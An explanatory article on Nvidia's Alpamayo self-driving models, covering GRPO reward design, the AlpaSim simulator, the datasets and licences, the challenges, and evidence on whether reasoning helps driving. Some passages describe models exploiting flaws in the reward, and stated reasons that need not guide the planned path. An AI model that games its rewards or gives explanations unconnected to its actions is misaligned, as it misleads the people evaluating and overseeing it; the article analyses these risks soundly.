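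Fine-tuning taught the model the format for its reasons and made its paths somewhat more accurate, but the researchers list several remaining problems. The model can copy mistakes in the labels, memorise common phrases or name causes that are not in the scene. It can also plan a path that contradicts its reason. In one example, the model's reasoning was to stop at a stop sign and then accelerate, but in its planned path the car stopped partway and never moved again.

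Such contradictions are unsurprising after this training. The recorded path always comes after the correct reason from the dataset, so the model is never trained to plan a path after a reason it generated itself. The loss also has no separate penalty for ignoring the reason.

### Rewarding the better answers

The last stage, reinforcement learning, has the model practise on its own outputs. The model generates several reasons and paths for the same scene, a scoring system gives each pair a reward, and training makes the pairs with higher rewards more likely. Nvidia used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek also used to train its reasoning model R1. The reward has three parts:

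- **Reasoning quality.** A large reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1 or Cosmos-Reason, compares the trace with the label and grades it from 0 to 5. A 5 means that the behaviour and the causes fully agree with the label. A 3 means that the behaviour is roughly right but the reasoning is incomplete or slightly wrong.
- **Reasoning-action consistency.** Software converts the path into meta-actions and checks them against the behaviour stated in the trace. The reward is 1 if both speed and steering match, and 0 if either does not or if the software can't identify a decision in the text.
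- **Path quality.** The model loses reward for straying from the human driver's path, for collisions and for jerk, which is how abruptly the acceleration changes.

GRPO compares each output with the others in its group. If output i has reward rᵢ and the group's average reward is r̄, its advantage Aᵢ and its weight wᵢ in training are:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

wᵢ = exp(β·Aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β·Aⱼ)

A larger β concentrates training on the best outputs. The table below shows the calculation for a group of four outputs in the pedestrian example, with β = 1. *WorkDrive* (2026), which applies the CoC format to roadworks, also uses groups of four. *Alpamayo-R1* doesn't give the relative weights of the three rewards, so the table divides the grade by 5, adds the consistency reward and subtracts an invented penalty for the path.

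| Output | Reason | Path | Grade ÷ 5 | Consistency | Path penalty | Reward | Advantage | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yield to the pedestrian | Brakes | 1.0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.9 | +0.9 | 0.48 |
| B | Yield to the pedestrian | Keeps its speed | 1.0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.09 |
| C | Keep speed, the road is clear | Keeps its speed | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.11 |
| D | Slow down for the car ahead | Brakes | 0.6 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.5 | +0.5 | 0.32 |

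The average reward is 1.0. If all four outputs had the same reward, each would have a weight of 0.25. Here, training raises the probability of A most and that of B least. The probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to 1, so a large increase for A leaves less for B. The full formula also penalises the model for moving too far from its fine-tuned version. Without this penalty, the model might lose its general language ability while exploiting flaws in the reward.

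If the reasoning grade were the only reward, training would encourage A and B equally, even though B drives at the pedestrian. With only the consistency reward, C would score as well as A, because C's reason and path agree even though both are wrong.

This stage takes a lot of computation, since the model has to generate several outputs for every scene and another large model has to grade them. The researchers therefore favoured clips where the model's probabilities conflicted with the rewards, such as when it gave a low-reward output a much higher probability than a high-reward one. They mixed in a similar number of random clips to keep the training varied.

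### What happened when the rewards changed

Nvidia's researchers tested the rewards by training the 0.5-billion-parameter model in four ways. For each scene, they evaluated the most likely of six outputs.

| Training | ADE | Reasoning grade | Consistency | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| + reasoning reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
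| + reasoning and consistency rewards | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| + reasoning, consistency and safety rewards | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

With the reasoning reward alone, the grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, while consistency fell from 0.62 to 0.53. The explanations became more like the labels, but the paths followed them less often. A developer who looked only at the grade would have missed that the explanations had become a less reliable guide to the car's next move.

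This can happen when training corrects the text but not the driving. Suppose the fine-tuned model fails to mention a construction barrier, gives a reason for driving straight on and plans to do so. The reason is wrong, but it matches the path. If the model then learns to write "nudge right to avoid the barrier" but still plans to drive straight on, its grade rises and its consistency falls. The path error fits this explanation, since it rose slightly, from 2.12 to 2.19 metres. Close encounters fell a little, however, so the driving did not get worse on every measure.

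Adding the consistency reward raised consistency to 0.85 and cut the path error to 1.92 metres. The lower path error is the more convincing result, because neither the reasoning reward nor the consistency reward measures the distance to the human driver's path. Together they can still reduce that error, because the reasoning reward moves the model's stated decision towards the human driver's, and the consistency reward moves the model's path towards its stated decision.

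The safety reward, which penalises unsafe or physically implausible paths, reduced close encounters the most. The rate was 6.9% before reinforcement learning, 6.2% after reinforcement learning without the safety reward, and 3.7% with it. The other scores changed little.

Nvidia's headline figures, a 45% improvement in reasoning and a 37% improvement in consistency, come from the version trained without the safety reward. With all three rewards, the improvements over fine-tuning are 42% and 34%. The table has no error margins, so small differences such as 4.5 against 4.4 may be due to chance.

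The reasoning and consistency scores probably make the model look better than it is, because they measure what the rewards trained it to do. *DriveMA* (2026) reports a similar result for another driving model, which states a basic manoeuvre before planning its path. A consistency reward raised the match between manoeuvre and path from 88.5% to 98.8%, but that score uses the same calculation as the reward.

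### What the consistency reward leaves out

Nvidia's consistency check compares only coarse actions. Its 14 meta-actions distinguish gentle from strong braking, but not braking in time from braking slightly too late. The check also doesn't test whether the stated cause is correct. In the example above, output D gets full marks for consistency because the car slows down as stated, even though the stated reason is wrong.

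The model can also earn this reward without using its reason to plan. The backbone could predict the car's likely actions from the images and then generate a reason that fits. The text would come before the path and match it, but changing the text might not change the path. A higher consistency score therefore doesn't establish that the reason influenced the driving.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a reward that comes closer to testing this influence. It compares the probability the model assigns to its own path after its own reason with the probability it assigns to the same path after a reason for a different manoeuvre. If the reason has no influence, the two probabilities should be about the same. But the reward can still be high when the reason and the path are both wrong, so it would also need a check against what a good driver would do.

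Training for consistency may also have drawbacks. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) names this reward as a probable cause of Alpamayo 1.5's 33.7-point drop on questions about cause and effect, although the argument is based on only three driving models.

### Which released models had reinforcement learning

Alpamayo 1, the 10-billion-parameter model that Nvidia launched at CES, did not go through this last stage, which Nvidia's researchers designed to make paths match reasons. According to Nvidia's *Alpamayo 1* documentation, the released model had only supervised training. The paper's examples of better reasoning after reinforcement learning, such as noticing the construction barriers, come from a much smaller model. Nvidia released code for this stage in April 2026, so developers can apply it to Alpamayo 1 themselves.

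NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to train Alpamayo 1.5, according to its *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026), and Alpamayo 2 Super, according to its *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*. The second announcement also introduced AlpaGym, a tool that uses GRPO in a simulator. The model drives continuously in the simulator, and training accounts for the consequences of its choices, whereas the method in the paper scores single plans for recorded scenes.

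Differences between Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5 could come from other changes as well as from reinforcement learning. NVIDIA lists a newer backbone, Cosmos-Reason2, for Alpamayo 1.5, and the model gained new abilities, such as answering questions. However, *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) treats the two models as differing only in reinforcement learning, the last training stage, and *VLADriveBench* (2026) describes them as having the same architecture.

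The documentation for Alpamayo 1.5 doesn't settle the matter either. It repeats the 45% and 37% improvements measured on the 0.5-billion-parameter model, then includes a leftover internal note to update the number once there is a 10-billion-parameter model.

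## How do AlpaSim and the open datasets work?

Nvidia's researchers run closed-loop tests in AlpaSim, a simulator that turns a recorded drive into a 3D scene and lets the model steer through it.

AlpaSim uses separate programs to render images, move the traffic, control the car and calculate its physics, according to NVIDIA's launch post for developers. The driving model runs as another program, and a central program passes data between them. Developers can therefore replace the driving model or the renderer and keep the rest.

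### Rebuilding a street from a recording

The images come from NuRec, Nvidia's software for reconstructing recorded drives. It uses Gaussian splatting, which represents a street as a huge number of small, soft-edged ellipsoids, each with its own position, size, orientation, colour and opacity. To draw an image, the renderer projects the ellipsoids onto the camera's view and blends the ones that cover each pixel, from nearest to farthest:

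C = Σᵢ cᵢ·αᵢ·(1 − α₁)·(1 − α₂)·…·(1 − αᵢ₋₁)

Here C is the pixel's colour, cᵢ is the colour of ellipsoid i, and αᵢ is its opacity at that pixel. If the nearest ellipsoid has an opacity of 0.8, it supplies 80% of the colour. The next one, with an opacity of 0.5, supplies half of the remaining 20%, and the last 10% comes from whatever is farther back.

The software finds the right ellipsoids by rendering the scene from the positions of the real cameras, comparing the results with the recorded images, and adjusting the ellipsoids to reduce the difference. AlpaSim uses a version of the method in which the scene changes over time as cars and pedestrians move. The renderer can then draw the street from places where no camera has been, such as a metre to the left of the recorded path.

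AlpaSim checks for collisions and road departures using each scene's ground surface and map rather than these images, according to *OpenLongTail* (2026), a paper on generating rare driving scenes. A blurred kerb might confuse the driving model, but it doesn't affect the scoring.

### One simulation cycle

With Nvidia's settings for the Alpamayo models, AlpaSim runs ten cycles per simulated second. Suppose the car is driving at 10 m/s and the road begins to bend left:

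1. The renderer draws what each camera would show from the car's current position.
2. The model receives these images, the car's recent motion and the route. It returns a trajectory, in this case a left bend with a 50-metre radius.
3. A controller converts the trajectory into steering and acceleration. It calculates where different commands would take the car over the next moments and picks the ones that follow the trajectory best.
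4. A vehicle model calculates how the car moves. AlpaSim uses a bicycle model, which treats the two front wheels as one and the two rear wheels as one. A car with 2.8 metres between its axles needs a steering angle of about 3.2 degrees for this bend. At only 2 degrees it would follow an 80-metre bend and drift to the right of its plan.
5. The other road users move, the simulator checks for incidents, and the clock advances by a tenth of a second.

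The car follows only the first tenth of a second of each 6.4-second plan before a new plan replaces it, so a 20-second scene takes 200 cycles.

AlpaSim can pause its simulated clock while the model computes. Li and colleagues measured 717 milliseconds per plan for Alpamayo 1.5, so 200 plans would take more than two minutes. Waiting that long for each plan would be dangerous on a real road, but it need not affect the driving in the simulator. Testers can add an artificial delay in AlpaSim. Without one, a good score doesn't show that a model is fast enough for a car.

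In the *Alpamayo-R1* paper's tests, a run ends when the car leaves the road or comes too close to another road user. The AlpaSim score is the average distance driven between such incidents. The tests used 75 difficult scenes of 20 seconds each, which come to 15 kilometres at an average of 36 km/h. Over such a short distance, a couple of incidents can noticeably change the score. Ten would give 1.5 km, and twelve would give 1.25 km. NVIDIA used 913 scenes to score Alpamayo 2 Super in August 2026.

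### Traffic that follows its recording

The other road users in the paper's tests kept to their recorded movements, so some incidents were not the model's fault. Suppose the human driver kept to 10 m/s with another car 15 metres behind at the same speed. If the model drives at 8 m/s, the car behind closes the gap in 7.5 seconds and hits it, although a real driver would have slowed down. Nvidia's researchers therefore also report an "at fault" score, which leaves out rear-end encounters.

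That score doesn't correct for errors that favour the model. A pedestrian who waited at the kerb for the human driver will also wait for the model, even if the model approaches much faster. A driver who left a gap in traffic during the recorded drive will leave the same gap for a model that pushes in.

### Images away from the recorded path

Rendering gets worse as the car moves away from the recorded path, because NuRec's images could only be compared with real ones along that path. For example, if the human driver passed a parked van, the cameras may not have recorded the pavement behind it. A little of that pavement comes into view if the simulated car is a metre to the left of the recorded path, and much more does at 4 metres. The renderer has little information about what to draw there.

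For this reason, the researchers excluded incidents in which the car strayed more than 4 metres from the recorded path, slightly more than a typical lane width. The rule prevents faulty images from causing false incidents, but it can also exclude real mistakes. If the human driver turned right and the model drove straight, the car would soon be more than 4 metres from the recorded path, and a crash on the far side of the junction would not count.

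A generative model could replace the reconstruction by producing each new camera image itself. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes such a renderer and a way to compare it with NuRec. The researchers changed only the renderer, kept AlpaSim's traffic, physics and starting positions the same, and tested several kinds of driving model. Any systematic difference in the driving should therefore come from the images. But even if a model drives equally well with both renderers, both could still differ from a real street in the same way.

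### Do simulated results predict real ones?

A basic check of a simulator is whether driving models plan as well from its reconstructed images as from real ones. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports this check for three models in a simulator other than AlpaSim that also uses Gaussian splatting. In open loop, the models' errors on real and reconstructed images were very close, but these images show the road from the recorded path, where reconstruction works best. In closed loop, one model's error grew much larger for the later seconds of its plans. Both poorer images and the model's own drift could have contributed to this.

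*Sim2Val* (2025), a study by Nvidia researchers, compares simulation with road tests. The researchers selected intersections, bends and stops from real drives by an end-to-end system. For each, they replayed 2 seconds of the recording, then simulated 8 seconds in closed loop. They found a high correlation between the simulated and real values of measures such as the car's distance from the lane centre.

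The aim was to get more out of road tests, not to replace them. A small set of real drives may happen to be unusually easy or hard. If simulated and real results rise and fall together, many cheap simulated drives can reveal this, and the researchers can correct for it. Suppose they have n real drives with simulated copies, plus k other simulated drives. With the best correction, the variance of the estimate is multiplied by:

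1 − ρ²·k / (n + k)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two kinds of result. In one of the paper's comparisons between test platforms, ρ² was 0.568 for an overall score at intersections, so even unlimited simulation would reduce the variance by no more than 57%. Nvidia reports a reduction of up to 83% for real-world measures in its launch post, which is as useful as having about six times as many real drives.

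Those results are good for ordinary driving over a few seconds, but they are weaker evidence about crashes, which are much rarer and may happen after the car has moved well away from the recorded path.

### Training inside the simulator

AlpaGym, the reinforcement learning tool that NVIDIA announced in mid-2026, runs the model through AlpaSim's scenes and calculates a reward for each whole drive. In a tutorial, NVIDIA suggests starting with a simple reward:

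reward = progress − 10·(collision) − 5·(road departure) − 0.01·(distance from the human's path)

Collision and road departure each count as 1 if they happen and 0 if they don't. Suppose progress is the share of the route completed, and a truck partly blocks the lane. A car that squeezes past and stays within 2 metres of the human's path gets a reward of 1 − 0.02 = 0.98. A car that waits behind the truck might complete 60% of the route and end up 10 metres from the human's position, for a reward of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. A collision while squeezing past would reduce the reward to −9.02.

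Even with the collision penalty, squeezing past scores higher on average than waiting if it causes a collision in fewer than about 5% of attempts. A collision rate near 5% would be unacceptable on a real road. Nvidia presents the formula only as a first version and advises developers to add terms for the failures they see.

AlpaGym also includes simulated road users that react to the car. A traffic model based on CAT-K ("closest among top K") controls them. Small errors build up in a traffic model trained only on recordings, just as they do in a driving model. CAT-K therefore trains the model on traffic it has simulated itself. For each road user, it takes the model's K most probable next movements, picks the one closest to the recording, and continues from there. This exposes the model to its own errors during training while keeping the simulation close enough to the recording for the model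 to learn from it.

The simulated drivers may still be more patient than real ones, however, and a model trained among patient drivers could learn to push in.

According to NVIDIA's *AlpaGym* project page, the software is in "early but active development" and supports only Alpamayo 1.5, which needs two graphics processors for training. The tutorial ends with a trained model, and developers have to measure on separate scenes whether the driving has improved.

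### What the datasets contain

The main Physical AI dataset had 310,895 clips at launch. In August 2026, NVIDIA listed 306,152 clips from more than 2,500 cities, totaling 133 terabytes. Seven cameras recorded every clip. Three wide-angle cameras covered the front and sides, two covered the rear corners, and two telephoto cameras pointed straight ahead and straight back. Nearly all the clips also have data from lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and about half have radar data.

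Only a small part of this material is ready for the simulator. By August, Nvidia had reconstructed more than 1,500 scenes, up from about 900, or roughly 8 hours of driving. Developers can also load the scenes into CARLA, another open simulator, according to Nvidia's *Get Started with NuRec*. To reconstruct a drive themselves, they first have to convert it to a format called NCore. Nvidia has converted about 1,100 clips, adding automatically estimated 3D boxes around objects and more accurate camera positions.

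The clips had no reasoning labels at launch. Nvidia announced the labels on 16 March 2026, but they were not yet in the dataset. It later added 1,728 labels for 1,450 training clips and 349 labels for 290 validation clips, all checked by people.

That is less than 0.1% of the 3 million reasoning traces that Nvidia used to train Alpamayo 1. Outside researchers can use the labels to test or adapt a model, but not to repeat Nvidia's training. They can produce more labels with Nvidia's automatic labelling software, which works with a vision-language model of their choice, but no one would check those labels unless the researchers arranged it.

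Another dataset, NVIDIA's *CASCADE*, adds more detailed explanations to 2,066 of the clips, which total about 11.5 hours. Human annotators recorded what each relevant road user did and linked actions to their causes, and a second person reviewed every clip. For example, a label can link the car's braking to a yellow light, or another driver's braking to a pedestrian. Researchers can use these labels to find all the clips in which the car slowed down because of a pedestrian, without also finding those in which pedestrians had no effect on the car.

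### What the data licence allows

Nvidia publishes AlpaSim's code under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, but the data have much stricter terms. The licence on the page for NVIDIA's *PhysicalAI Autonomous Vehicles NCore* allows companies and researchers to use the data only for internal development of automated driving "using NVIDIA technology". They may not pass the data on or create derivative works. The licence expires 12 months after the first download, and users must then destroy their copies.

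Commercial development is possible under these terms. CASCADE is more restrictive, since its licence allows only non-commercial research and Nvidia approves each user individually.

The licence also treats benchmark results "relating to the Dataset" as confidential information. A literal reading could prevent a university from publishing its model's results on the data. Nvidia apparently doesn't intend this, since it runs public leaderboards based on the same collection, but a cautious research group might want written permission.

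### Comparison with other driving datasets

Nvidia's collection is unusually large and varied for a public dataset with camera recordings. Some smaller datasets have more detailed labels.

| Dataset | Approximate size | Location | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical AI | 1,700 hours | 25 countries | Cameras, mostly lidar, about half with radar; about 2,100 reasoning labels |
| nuPlan | 1,200 hours | 4 cities | Maps and tracks of road users; cameras and lidar for about a tenth |
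| nuReasoning | 111 hours | Several cities | Cameras, lidar, maps and object labels; focus on reasoning |
| nuScenes | 5.5 hours | Boston and Singapore | Cameras, lidar, radar and hand-drawn 3D boxes |

The dataset closest in purpose is nuReasoning, which the self-driving company Motional (2026) released in September for training models on rare situations. It has 20,000 clips, while Nvidia's main dataset has about 15 times as many, but only 1,740 of Nvidia's clips had public reasoning labels in August.

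### The closed-loop driving challenge

Nvidia opened two public competitions in June 2026. In NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026), teams submit driving models, which the organisers run on private scenes. One track uses Nvidia's own recordings from nine countries, including Germany, Japan and the United States. The other uses nuPlan and is meant to be easier to enter.

The leaderboards show a safety measure and a Policy Capability Score. The second comes from item response theory, a method for scoring exams whose questions differ in difficulty. In the simplest version, a model with ability θ succeeds in a scene of difficulty b with probability:

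P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

A model with an ability of 1 would succeed 73% of the time in a scene of difficulty 0, and 27% of the time in one of difficulty 2. The method estimates the models' abilities and the scenes' difficulties together from the results.

Entries to the challenge don't have to use Alpamayo. *Lao Siji* (2026) describes one based on openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. Collecting simulated drives and training on them took about 36 hours of graphics processor time, so a small team could repeat the process. In the track with Nvidia's data, according to the paper, other road users replay their recorded movements. They therefore don't react to the car being tested, even though AlpaGym has reactive traffic.

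The organisers corrected the scoring several times. In an early version, a car could receive violations in some scenes even if it followed the human driver's path exactly. On 22 October they fixed an error that had produced false failures, re-evaluated the existing entries and updated the leaderboards. Scores from before that date may therefore be wrong.

As of late October, the final runs had not taken place. The organisers aimed to decide the winners on 15 November for Nvidia's track and 23 November for nuPlan, and to present the results at the NeurIPS 2026 conference.

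### The reasoning challenge

NVIDIA's *Physical AI AV Reasoning Challenge* (2026) tests a model's explanations without having it drive. The model receives a clip of a rare situation and generates up to six explanations of what matters in the scene and what the car should do. Another model, AlpaJudge, compares each explanation with a hidden human label and scores it from 0 to 1. The ranking uses only the first explanation, so a team can't improve its rank by submitting several different ones.

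In August, Nvidia reported scores on its reasoning benchmark of 0.502 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 0.433 for Alpamayo 2 Super and 0.414 for Alpamayo 1.5. In October, the challenge's organisers removed 15 clips from the test set because CASCADE contained human explanations for them. The set now has 260 events from 199 clips, so newer scores may not be directly comparable with those from August.

A second track, which has no prize, ranks automatic labelling systems on the 290 validation clips. The human labels for those clips are already in the downloadable dataset, so a high score could come from a system trained on them. Nvidia scheduled the challenge's final results for 15 November and the announcement of the winners for early December.

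## Does reasoning make the model drive better?

Nvidia's tests suggest that reasoning helps somewhat. When a small version of Alpamayo learned to write a reason before each plan, its paths came closer to the human driver's, especially in difficult situations. The evidence that reasoning makes driving safer is much weaker. The best-known figures also come from a model with 0.5 billion parameters, a twentieth the size of the released Alpamayo 1.

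### The same model with and without reasons

To isolate the effect of reasoning, Nvidia's researchers started from a model that could already plan paths and fine-tuned copies of it on the Chain of Causation clips. One copy learned only the human driver's path. A second learned to state meta-actions, such as "gentle decelerate", before the path, and a third learned to write a full reason before it. They then tested the copies on clips kept out of training. The table shows the minADE over about six seconds that *Alpamayo-R1* reports. In some tests the model also received the route, such as whether to turn at the next junction.

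| Test clips | Parameters | Path only | Meta-actions and path | Reason and path | Gain from reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no route | 0.5 billion | 0.971 m | 0.988 m | 0.955 m | 1.6% |
| Ordinary, no route | 3 billion | 0.976 m | 0.927 m | 0.908 m | 7.0% |
| Ordinary, with route | 0.5 billion | 0.834 m | 0.821 m | 0.794 m | 4.8% |
| Hard, with route | 0.5 billion | 0.994 m | 0.928 m | 0.868 m | 12.7% |

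Nvidia's claim of "up to a 12% improvement" comes from the last row. Reasons helped in every row and most on the hard clips, which fits Nvidia's argument about rare situations. But meta-actions alone produced about half of the gain on those clips (0.066 of 0.126 metres), so much of the benefit may come from committing to a manoeuvre before planning it, rather than from stating the reason for it.

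Most of the improvement is in the later part of the plan. Over the first three seconds, the error on the hard clips fell only from 0.315 to 0.290 metres. A car replaces its plan long before six seconds have passed, but the later seconds still matter because they show whether the plan is to stop or keep going.

Knowing the route made a bigger difference than reasoning, cutting the small model's path-only error on ordinary clips by 14%, from 0.971 to 0.834 metres.

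These comparisons can't show why reasons help. Writing reasons may teach the network during training which parts of a scene matter, or the text may help it while it plans. Testing a version that trained with reasons but planned without them could separate the two effects, but the comparisons don't include one. If the benefit came entirely from training, the car could skip the text and plan faster. Writing the reason took up most of the planning time in Nvidia's speed test, and open-loop scores don't count this delay.

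The gain may also arise because minADE counts only the best of six paths. Six different reasons could lead to more varied paths, making it more likely that one lands near the human driver's. This probably explains only a small part of the gain on hard clips, because minADE rose by just 0.018 metres when Jeon and colleagues made all six of Alpamayo 1's paths share one reason. But the gain in the table's first row is smaller than that, and the table has no error ranges.

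### Seventy-five simulated scenes

The researchers also compared a path-only model with a reasoning model on their 75 difficult AlpaSim scenes. Neither model received the route. The figures below are from the first version of the paper, published in October 2025.

| Measure | Path only | With reasons | Difference ÷ uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-road rate | 17 ± 3% | 11 ± 2% | 1.7 |
| Close encounter rate | 4 ± 3% | 3 ± 2% | 0.3 |
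| Distance between incidents | 0.38 ± 0.04 km | 0.50 ± 0.08 km | 1.3 |
| Distance between at-fault incidents | 0.86 ± 0.11 km | 0.87 ± 0.18 km | Under 0.1 |

The last column is a rough check on whether chance could explain each difference. The paper's table doesn't define its ± ranges, but if they are standard errors, the uncertainty of a difference is:

s = √(s₁² + s₂²)

For the off-road rate, the uncertainty in the difference is √(3² + 2²) = 3.6 percentage points. The observed difference is 6 points, or 1.7 times the uncertainty. Researchers usually want a ratio of about 2 before they treat a difference as real, and none of the four results reaches it. The off-road result comes closest, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The distance between incidents may have improved too, but the other two rows provide no evidence of an improvement.

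The percentages also make the improvements sound larger than they were. Out of 75 scenes, the number in which the car went off the road fell from about 13 to 8. The number with close encounters fell from three to about two, which Nvidia described as a 25% reduction.

### A probable mix-up in the table

The four rows are inconsistent. The at-fault score excludes only rear-end encounters, so the share of those encounters can be calculated from the two distance scores. For the path-only model, 0.38 / 0.86 = 44% of incidents were its fault, so the other 56% must have been rear-end encounters. A run ends at its first incident, so incidents happened in 17% + 4% = 21% of scenes. Rear-end encounters should therefore have happened in about 12% of scenes, but the table reports close encounters of every kind in only 4%.

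The numbers do fit if the labels of the first two rows are swapped. Close encounters would then have fallen from 17% to 11%, and the off-road rate from 4% to 3%. Nvidia's January 2026 revision of the *Alpamayo-R1* abstract supports this reading. The abstract now reports a 35% reduction in close encounters, which matches a fall from 17% to 11%, and no longer mentions the off-road rate. Nvidia's catalogue page for Alpamayo 1.5 still has the old wording.

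With the labels swapped as in the correction, the same arithmetic puts close encounters that were the model's fault at about 5% of scenes, with or without reasons. Almost all the improvement would be in rear-end encounters, which would fall from about 12% of scenes to 6%.

The cars behind can't brake for the model in this test, so the reasoning model may have had fewer incidents because it did less unnecessary braking. That would be an improvement, but the score would overstate it, because most drivers behind the car on a real road would have slowed down.

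### Model size and training data

A larger model or more data can also reduce the path error. In a separate experiment, Nvidia's researchers compared models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on the same driving data. The largest had an 11% lower minADE than the smallest, but part of that difference may be due to the smallest model's different image encoder. Increasing the training data from 100,000 to 2 million clips cut the smallest model's error by 14%.

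These gains are similar to the 12.7% gain from reasons on hard clips and larger than the 4.8% gain on ordinary clips with a route. The comparison is approximate because the experiments used different test clips and training budgets.

Reasons may help larger models more. On ordinary clips without a route, they reduced the error by 1.6% in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and by 7.0% in one with 3 billion. Without reasons or meta-actions, the larger model was no better than the smaller one, with an error of 0.976 metres against 0.971. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, so these results don't show whether a 10-billion-parameter model would benefit even more.

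Nvidia's headline figures are therefore a weak guide to the released models. The 12% improvement comes from the 0.5-billion-parameter model, and the paper doesn't give the size of the model in the closed-loop comparison. Nvidia's catalogue page for the 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo 1.5 nevertheless repeats the fall from 0.994 to 0.868 metres.

### The road test

Nvidia's researchers also tested the model in a car on city streets. According to the paper, it handled complex urban traffic "without human intervention". In the one example shown, the car stops at a red light and turns after the light changes to green.

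The paper doesn't give the distance driven, the number of trips, the city or the size of the model. The distance is the most important of these. If a car drives n kilometres without an intervention, a rough 95% upper limit for the true rate is 3/n interventions per kilometre. After 30 kilometres without an intervention, the car might still need one every 10 kilometres on average, whereas after 30,000 kilometres the limit would be one every 10,000 kilometres.

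The road test shows that the system can run in a car, but not whether reasoning makes it drive better. The researchers conclude that the improvements they saw in simulation carried over to real roads. To support that, they would have needed to test a path-only model on the same roads, and the paper doesn't describe such a comparison.

### Models that plan just as well without reasons

In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), Song, Huai and colleagues found no clear benefit from reasoning in other driving models. They suspected that such models plan mainly by continuing the car's recent motion, and that the written reasons are a by-product.

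To test this, the researchers built DriveMind, a set of about 50,000 samples from the nuPlan dataset. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote a reason for each sample, using the correct positions of nearby objects and the path the human driver then took. People checked about 5,000 of the samples and found two that needed a new reason.

The main model in the experiments was Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters. Besides camera images, it received a text with the car's current motion, its recent positions and its navigation goal. The researchers call this text the priors. They trained separate copies of the model with different parts of the information missing, then tested each on 200 scenes from each of 14 kinds of scenario. These are the results for three-second plans, with scores out of 100:

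| What the model had | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, priors and reasons | 92.6 | 92.4 | 2.15% |
| Images and priors | 92.6 | 92.6 | 2.55% |
| Priors only | 92.9 | 92.5 | 2.45% |
| Images and reasons | 54.6 | 79.2 | 6.58% |

Removing the reasons, or both the reasons and the images, made almost no difference. Removing the priors made the plans much worse. The results were similar for a second vision-language model, LLaVA-1.6.

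Song and colleagues call their explanation the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis, and further tests supported it. When they replaced the decision in the model's reason with an incompatible one from another scene, the closed-loop score fell only from 92.4 to 92.2. They also mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent motion, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. In every case they inspected, the model still gave the correct reason for the scene but planned a path in the opposite direction.

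They also looked at attention, a measure of how strongly a network draws on each part of its input. As the model generated the path, 27% of the final layer's attention went to the priors, 19% to the reason and less than 2% to the images. The reason's share is not negligible, but attention alone doesn't show how much a piece of text affects the result.

Reinforcement learning didn't help either. After training with GRPO, which Nvidia also uses, the reasoning model's closed-loop score fell slightly to 91.7. But the training rewarded only accurate positions, accurate speeds and the right output format. Nvidia's training includes a consistency reward for paths that match the model's stated reason.

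The experiment is a weak test of reasoning. A model given no images scored 92.9, so most of the scenes can't have required the car to react to anything in the images. Over three seconds, a car usually keeps doing what it was already doing, so noticing a pedestrian and explaining why the car should yield can't raise the score much.

Nvidia's results are similar under comparable conditions. On ordinary clips with a route, reasoning reduced the model's three-second error by only 8 millimetres, from 0.262 to 0.254 metres. The 12.7% gain was over six seconds on hard clips, where continuing the recent motion works less well. Both studies can be right. Song and colleagues show that good average scores are possible without reasoning, while Nvidia's results on hard clips suggest that it helps in some situations that have little effect on the average.

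Song and colleagues didn't test Alpamayo, which plans its path with a separate action expert instead of writing it out as text. But Alpamayo also receives the car's last 1.6 seconds of motion, so it could learn the same shortcut. Manalu and colleagues point out that comparing models trained with and without reasons can't show whether a particular model's path depends on its stated reason. Testing that requires changing the reason inside a trained model. Song and colleagues did this kind of test when they swapped decisions, but only on their own model.

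### How the released models score

Outside tests of the released models have produced much worse results than Nvidia's test on 75 scenes. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), a paper on a competing driving model, includes a rerun of Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim. Alpamayo 1.5 had a close encounter in 37% of runs and was at fault in 11% of all runs. It drove an average of 0.23 km between incidents and 0.45 km between those that were its fault. After reinforcement learning, the competing model had the same at-fault encounter rate but drove shorter distances, averaging 0.16 km between incidents and 0.37 km between at-fault ones.

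About 70% of Alpamayo 1.5's close encounters were therefore not its fault, which again shows how much the result depends on the surrounding traffic. A car can also get a good at-fault score by driving so slowly that others run into it. DriveWAM, another model in the same comparison, had a better at-fault score than Alpamayo 1.5 (0.53 km), but its progress was only 35% and it had close encounters in 56% of runs.

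Li and colleagues made a faster version of Alpamayo and tested both versions in 100 randomly chosen scenes. The original left the road in 41% of them and the faster version in 32%.

Nvidia's own scores for the released models are higher. Its documentation lists an AlpaSim score of 0.73 ± 0.01 km over 910 scenes for Alpamayo 1 and 1.50 ± 0.13 km over 913 scenes for Alpamayo 2 Super, about twice as high. With that many scenes, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

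The open-loop scores improved too. Alpamayo 1 had a minADE of 1.22 metres on 937 difficult samples, and Alpamayo 2 Super had 0.911 metres on 1,434. The samples differ, so some of the improvement could come from an easier test.

The scores also don't show that better reasoning caused the progress. Alpamayo 2 Super is more than three times as large as Alpamayo 1, can use seven cameras instead of four, and had more training data as well as reinforcement learning. Any of these changes could have improved its driving, and the scores don't include a version of either model without reasoning.

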